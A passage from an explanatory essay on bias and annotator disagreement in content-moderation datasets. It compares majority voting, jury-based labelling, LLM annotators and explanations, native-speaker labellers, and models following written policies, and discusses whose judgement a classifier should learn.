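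Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, and using them changed 14% of the verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. The changed verdicts show that the choice of jury matters in practice, but they don't show that the new verdicts were better. The jurors' ratings are also predicted by the model, some from only about 20 ratings per person. Drawing many juries protects against errors about a few people, but not against errors about a whole group.

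#### Three votes out of ten

Suppose ten people label a post about a small religious group. Three belong to the group and call the post hateful. The other seven don't belong and call it harmless. Assume that the models predict everyone's label correctly and other members of the group would agree with the three.

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 of 10 votes for "hateful" | Harmless |
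| Predict each labeller, then vote | 3 of 10 predicted votes for "hateful", with high disagreement | Harmless, but could go to a reviewer |
| Sort labellers into three like-minded groups, then vote | 1 of 3 groups for "hateful" | Harmless |
| Jury of 12 with four seats for the religious group | 4 of 12 votes for "hateful" | Harmless |
| Jury of 12 with eight seats for the religious group | 8 of 12 votes for "hateful" | Hateful |

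Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure disagreement by multiplying the shares on each side. Here three of the ten people chose "hateful", which gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This is close to the maximum of 0.25, so the post would be a strong candidate for review. Under a plain majority vote, the training data would not show the disagreement. If the platform paid for only three labels per post, the label would also depend on which people it happened to choose. Of the 120 possible panels of three from these ten people, 22 (18%) would have a majority for "hateful".

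A majority vote can also remove a friendly post that uses a reclaimed slur, if seven outsiders call it hateful and only three members of the targeted group recognise it as friendly. Giving the group more seats would restore this post and remove the first one. Only the jury method lets those three people's knowledge change the outcome directly, and this depends on someone deciding in advance how many seats they should have.

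Using LLMs as labellers could narrow the range of views further. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared four small models with people from several regions, looking at cases where a model chose a label that no person had chosen. In most of their comparisons, the models least resembled men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues suspect that the text used to train the models under-represents these men's views.

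The evidence for this is thin. About 22% of the 169 men were among the quarter of labellers closest to the models. If the group made no difference, the expected share would be 25%, or about six more men, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. When the researchers took the models' profiles and the people's labels from the same dataset, these men came last for only two of the four models.

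### Helping reviewers and choosing labellers

Another approach is to give people information they may lack. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 online workers act as moderators and judge 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten were harmless but looked toxic. Some workers saw only the post. Others also saw an explanation, which named the group the post targeted and the stereotype it implied or, if the post was harmless, gave the reason it wasn't prejudiced. Experts wrote one set of explanations and GPT-3.5, an older LLM, wrote another.

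The experts' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 on harmless posts that looked toxic. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points, but this doesn't fit their other figures. Workers got 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts right with the experts' explanations, which implies about 56.9% without explanations. They got 56.4% right with GPT-3.5's explanations, which therefore apparently made no difference.

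Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for these posts were correct. When it described one subtly toxic post as harmless, the share of workers who judged the post correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. This looks like anchoring, so a model that misjudges posts about some group could lead reviewers to make the same mistakes through its explanations. Explanations also raised the typical time per post from about 11 seconds to 15, which is a lot for reviewers who already have to rush. Workers who saw only the name of the targeted group took just as long but were no more accurate.

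Workers still got more than a third of the subtly toxic posts wrong, even though the experts' explanations almost revealed the answer. Some may have disagreed with the experts about what counts as toxic.

A platform can also choose labellers who already know the language and culture. Native speakers labelled the posts in *AfriHate* (2025), which covers 15 African languages that earlier datasets had largely neglected. One of these is Moroccan Arabic, and CDT found that platforms gave posts in dialects of this kind to people who didn't speak them.

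Native speakers still disagree. Belay and colleagues give figures for 12 of the languages, and all the labellers of a post agreed on 81% of posts in Igbo but only 36% in Somali. Six of the 12 languages had only three labellers each, who labelled every post, so any prejudice that two of them shared could shape the whole dataset for that language. In five languages where some posts had four labellers, the team settled ties in favour of "hate". This rule makes a classifier stricter, and few of its users would notice it.

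Hiring native speakers should reduce mistakes caused by ignorance, but none of these studies measured by how much.

### Giving a model the written rule

An LLM moderator can work from a written policy without labelled examples. This is attractive because a platform can change a sentence in its policy in minutes, whereas retraining a classifier takes thousands of new labels.

A model can misapply a written policy even in a field with precise definitions. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, asked GPT-4o to mark the names of diseases in medical abstracts. Adding the guidelines written for human labellers raised its F1 from 0.36 to 0.46. Letting a model revise the guidelines after seeing its mistakes raised it to 0.50, and a human expert's revisions raised it to 0.58. The model often left out "tumor", which the guidelines counted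 as a disease, though the word can also mean just a lump. The revisions depended on comparing the model's answers with correct human labels, so labelled examples were still necessary.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested whether models apply the rule they are given or react to a general impression of harm. They wrote three rules, one against prominently offensive language, one against expressing harmful intent, and one against giving usable instructions for causing harm. They gave each rule on its own to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, and compared the verdicts on the same posts.

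A question about how to kill someone and get away with it expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it breaks the second rule but not the third. Llama, one of the open models, labeled it as breaking both. On posts where those two rules called for different verdicts, the models got both right in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, so models that score well below that must often give the same answer whichever rule they receive.

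The reference answers came from another model, GPT-4.1, which scored features of each post. The researchers then converted those scores into verdicts. Errors in the reference answers explain only part of the failure. In a check of 200 posts, the majority of five human labellers agreed with the reference answers 84% of the time on intent and 98% on instructions. If those disagreements were independent, a moderator that always matched the human majority would match the reference answers on both in about 82% of cases. All four models now have more capable successors, so the figures don't measure how well current systems perform.

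The result for the rule on offensive language matters most for bias. Under this rule, models were supposed to ignore mild, joking or quoted uses, but on one set of comments they followed it correctly only 57% to 63% of the time, mostly because they flagged too much. Zhang, Peng and Loftin did not compare groups, but a model that reacts to a swearword despite an instruction to consider how it is used will probably make more mistakes about people who swear in a friendly way. Chance and Chang found a similar problem. When they told ShieldGemma to permit reclaimed slurs, it also became more lenient towards real attacks.

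A written policy therefore moves human judgement to the people who write the policy and to the model's earlier training. Outsiders can see and challenge the policy writers' judgements. The training, which fills gaps in the policy and sometimes overrides it, is hard to inspect, and the people who wrote the training text or rated the model's answers did not know the platform's rules. Törnberg's finding that LLMs judge African American English more harshly shows that a platform can inherit a bias without collecting any labels of its own.

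### Whose judgement a classifier should learn

Better methods can't settle whose view should prevail when people understand a post and still disagree. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone in such cases, and that defaulting to a majority vote is also a choice about whose view to follow. They cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored an AUC of 0.95 against majority labels but only 0.73 when the evaluation properly counted the views of people outside the majority.

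One proposal is to train a classifier on a single published standard. Users can then know in advance what is forbidden, and the platform has to treat similar posts alike, regardless of which labellers were working that day. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this, since labellers agreed far more often when they had detailed guidelines. Critics usually reply that people write the standard, and applying it consistently doesn't help those whom its writers misunderstood. Meta, for example, enforced its rule on "shaheed" consistently for years. Defenders of published standards can answer that the Oversight Board was able to criticise that rule and get it changed precisely because it was a rule, whereas a prejudice spread across thousands of labels is much harder to challenge.

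Others would settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. This prevents any company or activist group from deciding whose feelings count, gives one person's error or grudge little effect, and limits any group's power to have criticism of itself removed. But the majority of a labelling workforce is not the majority of a platform's users or of the people a post affects. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that people with direct experience of a community are rare on the websites where researchers recruit labellers, so they will normally lose the vote. When the question is what a phrase means in a particular dialect, a majority who don't know the dialect shouldn't overrule the few who do. Supporters of majority voting could recruit a more representative workforce, but a small minority would still lose every vote in which no one else agreed with it.

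The argument for deferring to the people a post targets is that they suffer the harm if it stays up and often understand that harm best. Gordon and colleagues give the example of transphobic comments, which LGBTQ people may recognise more reliably than the general public. Deferring to the targeted group does not necessarily mean removing more posts, because outsiders were often the harsher judges in Suvarna and colleagues' study. However, it is hard to decide who speaks for a group. Giorgi and colleagues found that some groups were stricter than outsiders about hatred of themselves and others more lenient, and members of the same group also disagree with each other. Two groups may also have competing claims, as when a gay man criticises a religion and its followers feel attacked. This approach also requires sensitive information about labellers and gives the work of reading abuse to the people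 it hurts most. Its supporters can reply that giving a group more seats on a jury of labellers does not give it a veto, and that ignoring identity also harms people.

These positions are easier to reconcile if a platform separates what a post means from what its rules should forbid. Meaning is largely a matter of knowledge, so people who know the dialect or the community should have the most say, and their votes can still be combined to remove mistakes. What to forbid is a question of values, which is better settled by a published rule, provided that the people it affects can help write it and can challenge it afterwards. The two questions can't be separated when a rule forbids whatever "demeans" a group, because applying it requires deciding whose sense of being demeaned counts. If the policy doesn't specify this, the answer will depend on the labeller or the model.
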